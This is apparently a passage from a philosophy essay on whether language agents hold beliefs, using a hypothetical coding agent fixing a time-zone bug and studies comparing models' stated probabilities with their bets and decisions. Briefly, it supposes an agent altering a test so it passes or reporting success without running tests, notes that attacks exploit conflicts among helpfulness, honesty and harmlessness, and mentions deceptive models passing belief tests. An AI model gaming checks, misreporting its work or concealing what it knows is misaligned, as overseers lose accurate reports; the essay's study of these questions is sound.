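A language model outputs only text, so another program has to turn some of that text into action. The developer puts a description of each available tool into the model's input, including its name, what it does and what information it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a request in a fixed format, such as

`{"tool": "run_command", "command": "run the booking tests"}`

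The surrounding program checks each output for this format. It shows ordinary text to the user. When it finds a request, it carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation as text, and runs the model again. The model's next output can then depend on the result.

Vaughan (2026), in *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained*, describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A command may first need approval. If approval is refused, the program passes the refusal to the model, which can try something else. Otherwise the program runs the command in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the command can affect. It records the command's output, including error messages, and its exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded. The program adds all of this to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.

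OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. A user who asks for a repair might therefore read only two short messages while the agent opens files, edits them and runs tests. An observer who wanted to know what the agent believed would have far more evidence than those messages.

### An agent that takes a function to return UTC

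Suppose a New York company with a website for booking meetings asks a coding agent to make the site show each meeting in the viewer's time zone. The times come from a function called `start_time`. A comment beside the function describes its output as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard that defines the world's time zones. But last year a programmer changed the function to return New York time and forgot to update the comment.

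The agent reads the file and writes that `start_time` returns UTC. It works out that the function should return 16:00 for a noon meeting in New York in July, when the city is four hours behind UTC. It then edits the website's code to convert each time from UTC to the viewer's zone, and runs the company's tests. One test checks that a viewer in New York sees a noon meeting at 12:00, and it fails because the page now shows 08:00. The function had returned 12:00, which was already correct, and the agent's new code subtracted four hours from it.

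The agent runs a short command that prints what the function returns for that meeting. It gets 12:00 and writes that the comment must be out of date. It changes its own code to convert from New York time, corrects the comment and searches for other code that relied on it. It finds that the website has been sending reminder emails four hours early for the same reason. It fixes that code too and reruns the tests, which pass.

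| What the agent does | Disposition it manifests | Belief that the step fits |
|---|---|---|
| Writes that `start_time` returns UTC | Verbal | The function returns UTC |
| Works out that a noon meeting should come out as 16:00 | Inferential | The function returns UTC |
| Adds code that converts from UTC | Nonverbal | The function returns UTC |
| Prints the function's output when the test fails | Nonverbal, and part of the functional side of surprise | The function was supposed to return UTC |
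| Concludes that the comment is out of date | Inferential | The function returns New York time |
| Repairs the reminder emails | Nonverbal | The function returns New York time |

A human programmer with the same beliefs would do much the same things, nearly all of them by typing. The stereotype for this belief includes very little bodily action, unlike the stereotype for the belief that the pills are in the second drawer. So the agent can match most of the behavior in the stereotype without a body.

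The agent's actions also help show what it is trying to achieve. A chat assistant that wants to be truthful and one that wants a high rating may give the same answer. But an agent that only wanted the tests to pass could have changed the test to require 08:00, and one that only wanted to please the user could have reported success without running the tests. This agent checked what the function returns, which makes more sense if it wants viewers to see the right time and had believed the function returned UTC.

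One repair is still weak evidence of a disposition, because a disposition is a tendency and the agent might have been lucky. An engineer could run the agent a hundred times on copies of the website, rewording the comment or moving the function to another file, and count how often it checks the function and how often it changes the test. If it usually checked, we could reasonably say it tends to act on what it takes the function to return and to reconsider when the results don't fit.

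### The argument from Smallville

To argue that language agents have beliefs, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use much simpler systems, the residents of Smallville from Park and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023). They begin with narrow dispositionalism, and claim that a sentence in a resident's memory stream gives the resident the right behavioral and cognitive dispositions, because the program feeds stored sentences to the language model when the resident makes its plans. If the host of the Valentine's Day party has recorded that a neighbor likes jazz, it can mention this to another guest, infer that the neighbor would enjoy a band and plan to have one. In the same way, a stored sentence about what a resident wants gives it the dispositions for desire, and also affects which new observations it pays attention to.

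Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that most other theories of belief give the same result. An interpretationist would find it hard to explain the host's many conversations without supposing that it wanted to hold a party. The sentences in the memory stream also have meanings and affect what the agent does, which is what many representationalists require of beliefs. Some representationalists also hold that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that the inner language of Smallville's residents is English. In a companion piece, *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, they claim that people can predict what language agents will do from what the agents want and believe, just as people predict each other's behavior.

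Park and colleagues evaluated whether their agents behaved believably, not whether the agents believed anything. A good actor can play Hamlet believably without believing that his uncle killed his father. But the argument depends on whether the agents' memories guide what they do in enough different ways, rather than on how convincing the agents are.

A more serious problem is that an agent's stored sentences can fail to match its dispositions. Suppose a programmer alters an agent's memory so that it stores the opposite of every sentence and reverses each one back on retrieval. When the agent learns that there is beer in the fridge, its memory file will record that there is none, but the agent will still tell guests about the beer and take beer off the shopping list. A dispositionalist should say that this agent believes there is beer in the fridge, whatever the file contains.

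A stored sentence can also have no effect on what a Smallville resident says or does, because the program retrieves only a small part of each resident's record at a time and may never select that sentence. Conversely, a resident could say that Paris is the capital of France, and plan a trip accordingly, without having a sentence about Paris in its memory stream, because the language model learned about Paris in training. So a dispositionalist can agree that a stored sentence often explains an agent's behavior without having to say that the sentence is the belief.

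The philosopher Patrick Butlin has questioned whether language agents are agents. In the abstract of *The agency in language agents*, he points out that they select their outputs by querying a language model, which doesn't look much like pursuing a goal. According to teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, his test is that a system is an agent if and only if its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain some of its outputs. To have this sensitivity, it must modify itself in response to information about its goals, so that it becomes more likely to do things that achieve those goals over several steps. A system that only learns which output goes with which input, such as a program that labels photographs, doesn't pass.

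Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, think many language agents arguably do pass, especially if they have memory and reflection or developers have trained them on human preferences. The coding agent also seems to pass, because the failed test changes what it does next in a way that makes a working website more likely. But its weights stay the same throughout, so we can say it has modified itself only if we treat the growing conversation as part of the agent.

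Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) propose a more demanding standard. The history an agent can access, a repertoire of actions it can adapt, and its environment must always be able to influence its actions and goals. They concluded that language models did not yet meet this standard, but thought that combining the Smallville architecture with tools might help. Coding agents come close to that combination. They can consult a record of their past actions, get results from files and tests, and extend their repertoire by writing new scripts. They may still fall short on goals, since the user's request usually stays fixed while the agent works.

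### Whether a tool call is only more text

A skeptic might say that tools change nothing about what the model does. The model outputs tokens whether it is generating a message to a user that a file is out of date or generating a tool call to delete the file. The surrounding program deletes the file, and the model would have output the same call if that program had been disconnected.

But people also act by typing. When a woman pays a bill online, she only moves her fingers and the bank's computers transfer the money, but she has still paid the bill. If her connection had dropped without her noticing, she would have made the same movements and the bill would have gone unpaid. So what she does depends partly on what reliably follows from her movements. If a model's request reliably leads to a file being deleted, being text doesn't prevent the request from being part of an act of deletion.

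Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, notes that if people produced the outputs that language models do, we would assume that they wanted to be cooperative and believed their words were cooperative. He then asks whether we should assume the same about the models. The comparison with typing doesn't answer this, because the woman had reasons for paying the bill, and whether the model has reasons is part of the dispute, but it does remove one ground for saying no. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, define agency as the capacity to act upon the world and upon, or with, other agents. A system that edits a company's website fits that definition fairly easily.

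The skeptic also overlooks the results that the model gets back from its actions. A bare model continuing a transcript of a programmer at work will write both the command to run the tests and the test results, based on what usually appears in such transcripts, whereas a coding agent gets its results from running the code. In the booking example, the agent changed course because the page showed 08:00, which neither the user nor the model had expected. Such feedback gives the agent some of what Shanahan finds missing in a simple chatbot, which can't check whether the pot is full.

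How much tools help depends on the belief. A coding agent can check what a function returns, but it can't check whether somebody has moved a patient's pills unless the drawer has a sensor. Tools also let a system act on some beliefs that we might have thought mostly affected what it said. *Scattered thoughts on what it means for an LLM to believe* gives the example of asking an agent to book a trip to see the Eiffel Tower. If the underlying model takes the tower to be in Paris, we can predict that the agent will book flights to Paris. If the model didn't need retraining to do this, it already had the disposition when it lacked the tools, like the nurse on vacation.

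### Goals that come from someone else

Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about borrowed goals applies to the coding agent, whose main goal comes from the user's request. Millière and Buckner report that Butlin sets a higher standard for desire than for agency. To have desires, a system must use its goals in practical reasoning and must have acquired a coherent, integrated set of goals through learning. Most language agents get their goals from designers or users, so Butlin thinks they don't have desires in the way people do.

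Employees take goals from their employers too. A programmer may care nothing about meetings and still spend a week making the booking page work. But like the translator who wants to be paid, she does the work because of other desires of her own, and it is much less clear that the agent has any such desires. If a user gives it the opposite instructions tomorrow, it will probably follow those just as readily.

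This difference matters more for desire than for belief. Stalnaker's definition refers to a believer's desires "whatever they are" and doesn't restrict where they come from. A conscript who doesn't want to cross a field still shows by where he steps that he believes it is mined. The agent also has to work out many smaller goals that the user never mentioned. It printed the function's output and looked at the reminder emails because doing so would help with the main goal, given what it took to be true.

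Borrowed goals can make beliefs easier to identify. It is usually hard to change what a person wants without changing her beliefs, but an experimenter can do this to an agent by changing its instructions. Suppose we give copies of the coding agent the same misleading comment and different tasks. If the copies believe that the function returns UTC, one asked to show meetings in Tokyo time should add nine hours to each time. Another, asked to list the meetings that clash with a call at 15:00 UTC, should compare the times directly with 15:00. A third, asked to write a test that will catch anyone who changes the function's time zone, should write one that requires UTC. These edits have little in common except that each would be right if the function returned UTC. If the agent reliably makes them, the belief that it does explains the agent's behavior better than any one of the goals does.

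Someone who accepts Butlin's standard for desire could still say that the agent has only something like desires, so it doesn't fully satisfy Stalnaker's definition and has only something like beliefs. Millière and Buckner are similarly cautious about agency. They report Leonard Dung's proposal that agency has several dimensions and that language models score low on autonomy, because they need prompts, and on efficacy, because they don't interact directly with the physical world. They conclude that these systems are more like passive tools than actors that start things for themselves. The low efficacy score fits a chat assistant better than an agent that can change a company's records, but both need somebody to give them a task.

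### Whether trained dispositions are too shallow

Raphaël Millière has a different objection to taking models' behavior at face value. Developers train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims sometimes conflict. In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), Millière argues that most attacks on models exploit such conflicts, for example by making a harmful request look like one that a helpful assistant should grant. People can often resist a similar trick by thinking about which consideration matters more. Millière argues that training gives models only "shallow behavioral dispositions", and that the reasoning models of the time had not fixed the problem.

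His worry is about norms, but it also applies to belief. Schwitzgebel requires a believer to have the right dispositions across a wide variety of situations. If a model's refusal to help build a weapon disappears when somebody rewords the request, its tendency to treat a function as returning UTC might disappear just as easily. Millière and Buckner report evidence that superficial changes to the wording or structure of a task can make a model's performance collapse.

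But a lapse of the kind Millière describes doesn't always count against a belief. A caller who claims to be from the IT department may persuade an employee to read out her password. She still believes that strangers can misuse passwords, and she may be horrified when she realizes what she has done. Similarly, a model that complies with a clever request may continue to treat the information as dangerous in everything else it writes. Its disposition to refuse is fragile, but we would need other evidence to show that its beliefs about the danger are fragile too.

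Agentic work can also correct some of the instability. Suppose the coding agent treats the function's output as UTC in one file and, because the wording differs, as New York time in another. The two parts of the website will be inconsistent, and a test may well fail. The failure stays in the conversation and affects what the agent does afterwards. A chat assistant that contradicts itself gets no such correction unless the user notices.

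Long tasks create instability of their own, though, because they fill the model's input with material that may affect its later answers. According to AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), after Grok-4 had taken in 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy, without adversarial prompts, the stance of its outputs on political questions changed more than a quarter of the time. A person might also change some of her political views after reading a book of that length, and we wouldn't conclude that she had never held any. Researchers could test whether Grok-4 was responding to the arguments or only echoing the text by comparing the effects of a well-argued book and a badly argued one of equal length.

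An agent also can't test its political views the way it tests code. If its view of the proper size of government drifts as it reads, no result shows that something has gone wrong. So Millière's objection seems weakest for facts that an agent can check as it works, such as what a function returns, and much stronger for values and opinions.

### A robot whose pills have moved

Schwitzgebel thinks people will find it practically unavoidable to talk about robots' beliefs once robots work alongside them. He imagines a robot that assists a nurse. When it rolls into a client's room, it will be useful to ask whether it knows where the pills are. If it does, it will go straight to the right drawer. Otherwise, it will have to search.

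Schwitzgebel then adapts a test from developmental psychology. In the usual version, a child watches somebody put a toy away and leave the room. Another person moves the toy, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. In Schwitzgebel's version, someone secretly moves the pills while the robot is away. When it is time for the client to take them, the robot goes to the drawer where it left them yesterday. A natural explanation is that the robot believes the pills are still there.

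The robot's mistake lets us distinguish what it takes to be true from what is true. If the robot could follow a radio tag on the pill bottle, it would go to the new place, and the bottle's position alone would explain its route. Since it goes to the old drawer, the explanation must include something about the robot that no longer matches the room.

But a much simpler machine could make the same mistake. A cart could follow a fixed routine in which it rolls to the second drawer at six o'clock, opens it, closes its gripper and holds the gripper out to the client. If somebody moved the pills, the cart would offer the client an empty gripper. Schwitzgebel's robot, by contrast, tells others that the pills are in the drawer, and when it finds the drawer empty, it asks whether somebody has moved them. Then it searches or calls for help, or at least doesn't hold out an empty hand. Its behavior after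 the mistake is better evidence of belief than the mistake itself, just as the coding agent's response to the failed test is better evidence than its first edit.

The nursing robot is imaginary, but engineers have already used language models to control real machines. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite PaLM-E, a 2023 Google model that could interpret images as well as text and controlled a mobile robot. A robot that can move around and pick things up could still fail Schwitzgebel's test, because it would also have to remember where it put the pills, notice that they were missing and connect the empty drawer with what it had told the staff.

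A body may matter less for representing the world than for acting on beliefs about it. Millière and Buckner discuss an argument by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière that a language model's internal states can represent things outside language if training has selected those states for helping to produce factually accurate outputs. On this account, a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for such representation. A dispositionalist doesn't have to accept the account, but it suggests a useful distinction between the roles of body and training. The robot's body gives it more ways to act on the belief that the pills are in the drawer, while its training may do more to determine whether anything in it is about pills.

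### Feelings and skills

The nursing robot and the coding agent both stop when something unexpected happens, look into it and change what they do next. These are the functional signs of surprise, and a system can show them without feeling anything. More tools would give the agent more ways to act on its beliefs, and so would a better arm for the robot, but neither addition would produce experiences. Schwitzgebel says that robots like his would be paradigm cases of belief* but at best in-between cases of belief. A narrow dispositionalist has no reason to call them in-between cases, and she can say that the robot believes the pills are in the drawer.

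A defender of this view has to make sure that the agent has a particular belief and not just a skill. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, which brings the bicycle back under her. Most cyclists do this without believing anything about it, and many would deny doing it if asked. Similarly, a coding agent that has seen thousands of repairs to time-zone code in training might add a conversion whenever it sees a certain pattern, without believing that the function it is editing returns anything in particular.

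Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe Voyager, an agent that runs on GPT-4, plays the building game *Minecraft* and stores its skills explicitly. When Voyager makes a new item, the program adds the instructions to a library, and Voyager can then use them as a single action in making more complicated things. Suppose one entry makes a pickaxe from three diamonds and two sticks. If Voyager can only run the entry, it has a skill. The information begins to look like a belief if it also guides other things Voyager does, such as saving three diamonds when it plans to make a pickaxe, telling another player how many to collect, and working out that two won't be enough.

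Success at a task can't settle this by itself. Millière and Buckner distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability the task is meant to measure. A model may perform well because the task resembles something in its training data, or because a superficial feature of the problem correlates with the right answer. It may also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability in question. For example, a coding agent that knows what a function returns could fail to repair a website because it lacks permission to edit the file.

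Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model for states like beliefs is too fragile to rely on alone. They want researchers to combine it with severe tests of the model's behavior across many contexts. A test is severe if the system would probably fail it without the belief. Repairing the booking page isn't a severe test of whether the agent takes the function to return UTC, because an agent that was merely good at time-zone repairs might do just as well.

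A better test would change one fact and leave the familiar patterns in place. Researchers could give the agent two copies of the website that differ only in one line of a settings file, which makes the function return UTC in one copy and New York time in the other. They could then ask the agent to convert the times, predict what the function will return for a given meeting, and write instructions for a new employee. If its edits, predictions and instructions all changed with the setting, that would be good evidence of a particular belief about the function. If only its edits changed, and it told the new employee that the function returned UTC in both cases, the agent would be more like the cyclist, who steers correctly but wrongly explains how.

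## Whether a model's stated beliefs match its decisions

A coding agent could edit a website as if a function returned New York time and then tell a new employee that the function returns UTC. If language models often did this, what they say would be poor evidence of their other dispositions. A model could meet every condition for belief* in conversation and still make decisions as if it had never encountered the claim. If models' statements and decisions usually agree, however, asking a model what it thinks is an easy way to find out how it will act.

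A mismatch would also count against saying that the model has the belief. Even a narrow dispositionalist would consider a model that regularly made decisions contradicting its statements an in-between case, like Geraldine's belief about her son's smoking.

### The "use" criterion

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state of a model should meet before we treat it as a belief. The state should be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. It should be coherent, so that rewording a claim doesn't change how the model rates it. It should work the same way across different subjects. The fourth condition, called "use", is that the model should use the state, in a role appropriate for belief, to work out what to output. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

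To illustrate what it means for a model to use an internal state, they describe a person who is about to go out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose the model's internal activity marks the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change that activity so that it marks the sentence as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that state to choose. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state may carry information about umbrellas without affecting the recommendation.

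It is hard to test whether a model uses a belief, because what a belief leads the believer to do depends on what the believer wants, as in Stalnaker's definition. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help a deceptive model as well as a truthful one.

Herrmann and Levinstein also doubted that behavior alone could reveal a model's beliefs. Economists often measure how likely a person thinks something is by offering her bets or paying her for accurate forecasts. A model can't receive the money, and nobody knows whether it would care about money if it could. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore recommended looking inside the model, though they accepted that many theories of belief don't require internal representations.

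A dispositionalist can similarly ask whether a model that says something is likely also decides as if it were likely. Bets can help answer this even if the model has no use for money, because researchers can ask it which bet to recommend. A financial adviser's recommendations show what she expects a company's shares to do, even though she won't keep the profits, as long as she is trying to give good advice.

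### Bets against a stated forecast

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared the confidence of seven models with the bets they placed. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families.

The researchers first used a coin toss to check that the models understood betting. They told each model that a market put the probability of a fair coin landing heads at 0.25, gave it an imaginary $100 and asked it to maximize its expected winnings. At that price, a dollar bet on heads pays four dollars if the coin lands heads, or two dollars on average, so the best choice is to bet everything on heads. They also tried a market probability of 0.75, which makes tails the better bet. Five models bet the full amount on the right side both times. Llama chose the right side but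 bet the wrong amount, and Gemma chose the wrong side once.

The main experiment used questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. Pal and colleagues measured each model's confidence in two ways, by asking for a number and by reading the probabilities it gave to the answers "true" and "false". They then showed the model the market's probability and told it to bet in line with its beliefs. At most 79 percent of any model's bets were on the side that its own confidence favored. The GPT models chose the opposite side more often than not.

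When the researchers changed the goal from maximizing winnings to a more cautious one, the models still bet on the same side about 90 percent of the time. Something fairly stable was guiding the bets, but it wasn't the confidence that Pal and colleagues had measured.

If the models treated the market price as evidence, as a sensible bettor would, that could explain why a model might bet less, but not why it would switch sides. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 70 percent and then learns that the market price implies 90 percent. It might raise its own estimate to 85 percent, but the event would still be overpriced, so the model should still bet against it.

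A model that bets on the event anyway may be backing the likelier outcome and ignoring the price, a common beginner's mistake. If so, the experiment shows poor betting more than a gap between belief and action, because the forecast and the bet would both reflect the view that the event will probably happen. Most of the models avoided this mistake with the coin, but there they already had the right probability and only needed to compare it with the market's.

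Bets can also expose conflicts among a model's forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.60 to a stock rising tomorrow and 0.45 to its not rising. By her forecasts, 60 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the stock rises, and 45 cents is fair for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she spends $1.05 and gets back $1 whether or not the stock rises. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

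*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports how much a bettor could make in this way from the forecasts of 15 models. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 14 questions about each of 100 cases (one stock on one day). The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 percent of the money staked, reaching 0.1 percent in 48 cases and 1 percent in 6. These profits are small, though much larger than rounding could produce. The calculation assumes that the model would bet at its stated odds, and Pal and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that models would.

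### Testing reports without assuming what a model wants

Judging a model's beliefs by its bets requires assuming that it is trying to win them. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents two tests that don't depend on any particular assumption about the model's goals.

Researchers gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability p that each patient had a particular medical condition. In a separate conversation, they gave the same description and asked for a decision a: diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They kept the conversations separate so that the model couldn't fit its decision to a probability it had already given.

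Two of the four tasks used real patient data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two used statistical models built by an expert in pediatric medicine, one for children with a fever and one for crying children. Yamin and colleagues drew 200 cases for each task and ran each case five times. They tested GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout.

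Their sufficiency test checks whether p includes everything the model's decision reveals about the patient. If θ is 1 when the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise, the requirement is

a ⊥ θ | p

This means that once we know p, learning the decision should not help us predict whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model reports a 30 percent risk of heart disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them turn out to have it, so the reports look well calibrated. Suppose also that the model diagnosed heart disease in 40 of these patients, of whom 20 had it, and ruled it out in the other 60, of whom 10 had it. Its decisions separated patients with a 50 percent risk from patients with a 17 percent risk, although it had reported the same number for all of them. Yamin and colleagues write that such an agent must "know more than they say".

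The monotonicity test checks whether decisions move in the right direction as p rises. This is easy to state when there are only two options, because the model should diagnose the condition more often when it reports a higher probability. With three options, we also need to know how much each one gains or loses in value when the patient is ill. Let d(a) be the value of action a if the patient is ill minus its value if the patient is well, and let q(a, p) be how often the model chooses a when it reports p. Then, for any two reports with p lower than p′,

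Σ q(a, p) d(a) ≤ Σ q(a, p′) d(a)

where the sums run over the three actions. As the reported risk rises, the model should shift toward actions that are better suited to a sick patient. Yamin and colleagues don't choose the values of d themselves. They sort the reports into five groups from lowest to highest and search for any values, other than giving every action the same one, that make the choices fit. A model fails only if no such values exist.

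They summarize the result as a margin, which is the smallest step in the right direction between neighboring groups when d takes the most favorable values. The margin is positive if the choices always shift the right way and negative if they sometimes shift the wrong way.

All four models failed the sufficiency test on all four tasks. To see how serious the failures were, Yamin and colleagues predicted each patient's condition from p alone, then from p and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the prediction error, along with the monotonicity margin, both averaged over the four tasks. A smaller reduction is better because it means the reported p left out less information.

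| Model | Error reduction from adding the decision | Monotonicity margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 0.074 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between tasks. DeepSeek's decisions reduced the prediction error by 22 percent for heart disease but slightly increased it for crying children. Models did better on monotonicity, where the margin was clearly positive in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and task and clearly negative in only one, Llama on fever. In the other six, the results didn't rule out a margin of zero.

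A model's words and decisions may be two imperfect readings of one belief, so the sufficiency failures don't necessarily show that they come from different beliefs. If two imprecise thermometers hang in the same room, the second reading improves our estimate of the temperature even when we know the first. A model reasons afresh in each conversation and won't always reach exactly the same estimate, so its decision can add information about its view of the patient beyond the number it reported. Researchers could check this by averaging many reports for each patient. If the decisions still added information, the reports would be systematically leaving something out.

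Passing the tests is also limited evidence that a system believes what it reports. An agent that made decisions at random and reported random numbers would pass the sufficiency test, because its decisions would carry no information. Yamin and colleagues prove that if a system passes both tests, its behavior in that task is indistinguishable from that of some nearly rational decision-maker who holds the reported beliefs. They regard this as closer to failing to disprove the reports than to proving them, since a sophisticated deceiver could also pass. Indistinguishable behavior should impress a dispositionalist more than a representationalist, but only if it covers a wide range of situations, and here it covers three choices in a single kind of task.

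Yamin and colleagues also used a version of the law of total probability to check whether the models' probabilities were consistent with each other. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this test. A model's stated probabilities can therefore conflict with each other even when each is a fairly good guide to what the model will do.

### Predicting sixteen answers from one number

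In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, who also worked on the diagnosis study, suppose that a model has one degree of belief about each case and that every answer reflects it with some error. If so, an observer should be able to estimate the belief from some of the answers and predict the rest.

The study tested nine models on 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to discover who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the scientific domain, it read about a social science experiment and judged which of two conditions had produced the higher average result.

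For each case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs. One was a numerical probability, and two were multiple-choice judgments of how likely the claim was. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One of these answered a simple question, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. The other 12 answered four decision problems, each of which Smolin and Wilder posed in three ways, by giving the model a probability above which it should act, offering it a bet, or telling it how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

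The three versions are equivalent for anyone who wants the best average result. If a bet wins r points when the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, it is worth taking when the probability of disease is above

t = 1 / (r + 1)

If a model reports a 30 percent chance of kidney disease, it should accept a bet on the disease that wins 4 points or loses 1, because the expected value is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 points. It should refuse a bet that wins 2 points or loses 1, because the expected value is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points. The same reported probability also determines which screening decisions the model should make.

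| Threshold for acting | Equivalent bet | Equivalent costs | What a model that reports 30% should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | Missing a case is 2 times as bad as a needless screening | Refuse the bet and don't screen |
| 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 4 times as bad | Accept the bet and screen |
| 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 9 times as bad | Accept the bet and screen |
| 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 19 times as bad | Accept the bet and screen |

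Real models don't switch from always refusing to always accepting at an exact point. Smolin and Wilder therefore fitted an equation that gives the probability of saying yes to decision j when the model's degree of belief is z:

logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z)

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, so logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)). For prompt j, αⱼ reflects how readily the model says yes, and βⱼ reflects how sharply its choice depends on its belief. Both vary by prompt, while z is the same across all prompts for a given case. The researchers required β to be positive, so that a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. They set the scale of z by assuming that the model's reported probability equals z on average.

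The model's threshold, where it is equally likely to say yes or no, is at logit(z) = −αⱼ / βⱼ. For the bet that wins 4 or loses 1, α = 2.77 and β = 2 put the threshold at the correct value, 20 percent. A model with these values and a z of 0.30 would accept the bet about 75 percent of the time. With α = 13.86 and β = 10, the threshold would be the same, but the model would accept more than 99 percent of the time at that z. Smolin and Wilder found that weak models' choices depended only loosely on z, while strong models came closer to a sharp threshold.

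The researchers tested the equation by fitting it on some cases and using it to predict outputs for others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three probability judgments and predicted the 13 decisions, then estimated z from the decisions and predicted the judgments. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their outputs. Weaker models scored much lower on both measures, and scores broadly rose with general capability.

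Two further checks make the result for strong models more convincing. Smolin and Wilder gave each case a second hidden number, in case the outputs depended on two separate things, and the predictions hardly improved. They also fitted the equation to two of the three ways of posing a decision, or to two of the three domains, and predicted the third. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate, while those for weaker models became much worse. Someone who has seen a strong model's decisions about kidney patients can therefore predict much of what it will decide about werewolves, given the probability it assigns to each player being one.

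A single stated probability was nearly as useful as all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder measured how far each raised concordance above chance, which is 0.5, and divided the stated probability's gain by the other answers' gain. If all the other answers give a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gives 0.87, the share is 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93 percent. The share was over 90 percent for the best models but considerably lower for weak ones. At least in problems like these, we can learn most of what there is to know about a strong model's degree of belief by asking for it.

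### When the numbers don't match but the pattern does

Weaker models often used different thresholds depending on how the researchers framed the question. Many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act when the same problem was stated as a plain threshold. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Suppose a model reports a 30 percent probability for one patient and refuses the bet that wins 4 or loses 1, but accepts the same bet about another patient when it reports 50 percent. If it reliably accepts from 45 percent up, you can easily predict its bets from its reports, although the bets don't follow the instructions. Smolin and Wilder decline to call this irrational, since a risk-averse person would also refuse some bets with a positive expected value. They suggest that even the weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them as exact probabilities.

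Pal and colleagues would count many of this model's bets as inconsistent, because their betting experiment compares each bet with the model's reported confidence, taken at face value. So a consistently shifted threshold might explain some of the mismatches they found. Their models are also older than the strongest ones Smolin and Wilder tested.

Some evidence also supports the idea that reports and decisions are imperfect readings of the same belief. Smolin and Wilder repeated a version of the sufficiency test, using their estimate of z instead of a single reported probability. For highly capable models, decisions then added little information about the true answer, with an average violation below 5 percent on their scale. But the estimate of z drew on all 16 outputs, including the decision under test, so it was bound to absorb some information that a separate report would have missed. They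 also found that answers agree more closely when they continue the same stretch of reasoning than when they start afresh.

The high scores don't show that the models have beliefs, because a much simpler system could score as well. A calculator could work out a patient's risk of kidney disease from age, weight and blood pressure, and recommend screening or a bet whenever the risk is above the threshold for that choice. The calculated risk would perfectly predict all its outputs, yet most people would say that the calculator has no belief about the patient. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a skeptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

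A dispositionalist can explain what the calculator lacks. It doesn't reconsider when someone mentions that the patient's records belong to another man, or notice that a high risk of kidney disease is a reason to question one of his prescriptions. A language model can do both at least sometimes, so it matches more of the stereotype of belief. But the experiment measures neither ability, and the calculator would score better on it than any of the models.

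The decisions are also only text. A model that answers "Screen this patient" doesn't order a test, and the next question doesn't depend on its choice. All 16 prompts included an instruction to give reasoning first, so a strong model could write that the risk is about 30 percent, compare this with the threshold and choose accordingly. This would still show a disposition to decide from an estimate, but it is closer to solving a word problem than to the nurse going straight to the second drawer without telling herself where the pills are.

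### Deciding when to search, answer or stop

Calling a search tool is a simple example of a decision that does more than produce an answer. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues asked models trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII officially accepted as Christian, and measured the models' confidence in their answers. In a separate conversation, they asked the same questions but offered a search tool, which they described as reliable and told the models to use only if unsure.

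Nobody can say exactly how unsure a model should be before it searches, so the researchers checked only whether each model searched more often when its confidence was lower, scoring this from −1 to +1. Most scores were positive but well short of +1, and a few were close to zero. A consistently higher or lower threshold for searching can't explain these results, because it wouldn't lower the score. Models often answered without searching even when their confidence was near zero.

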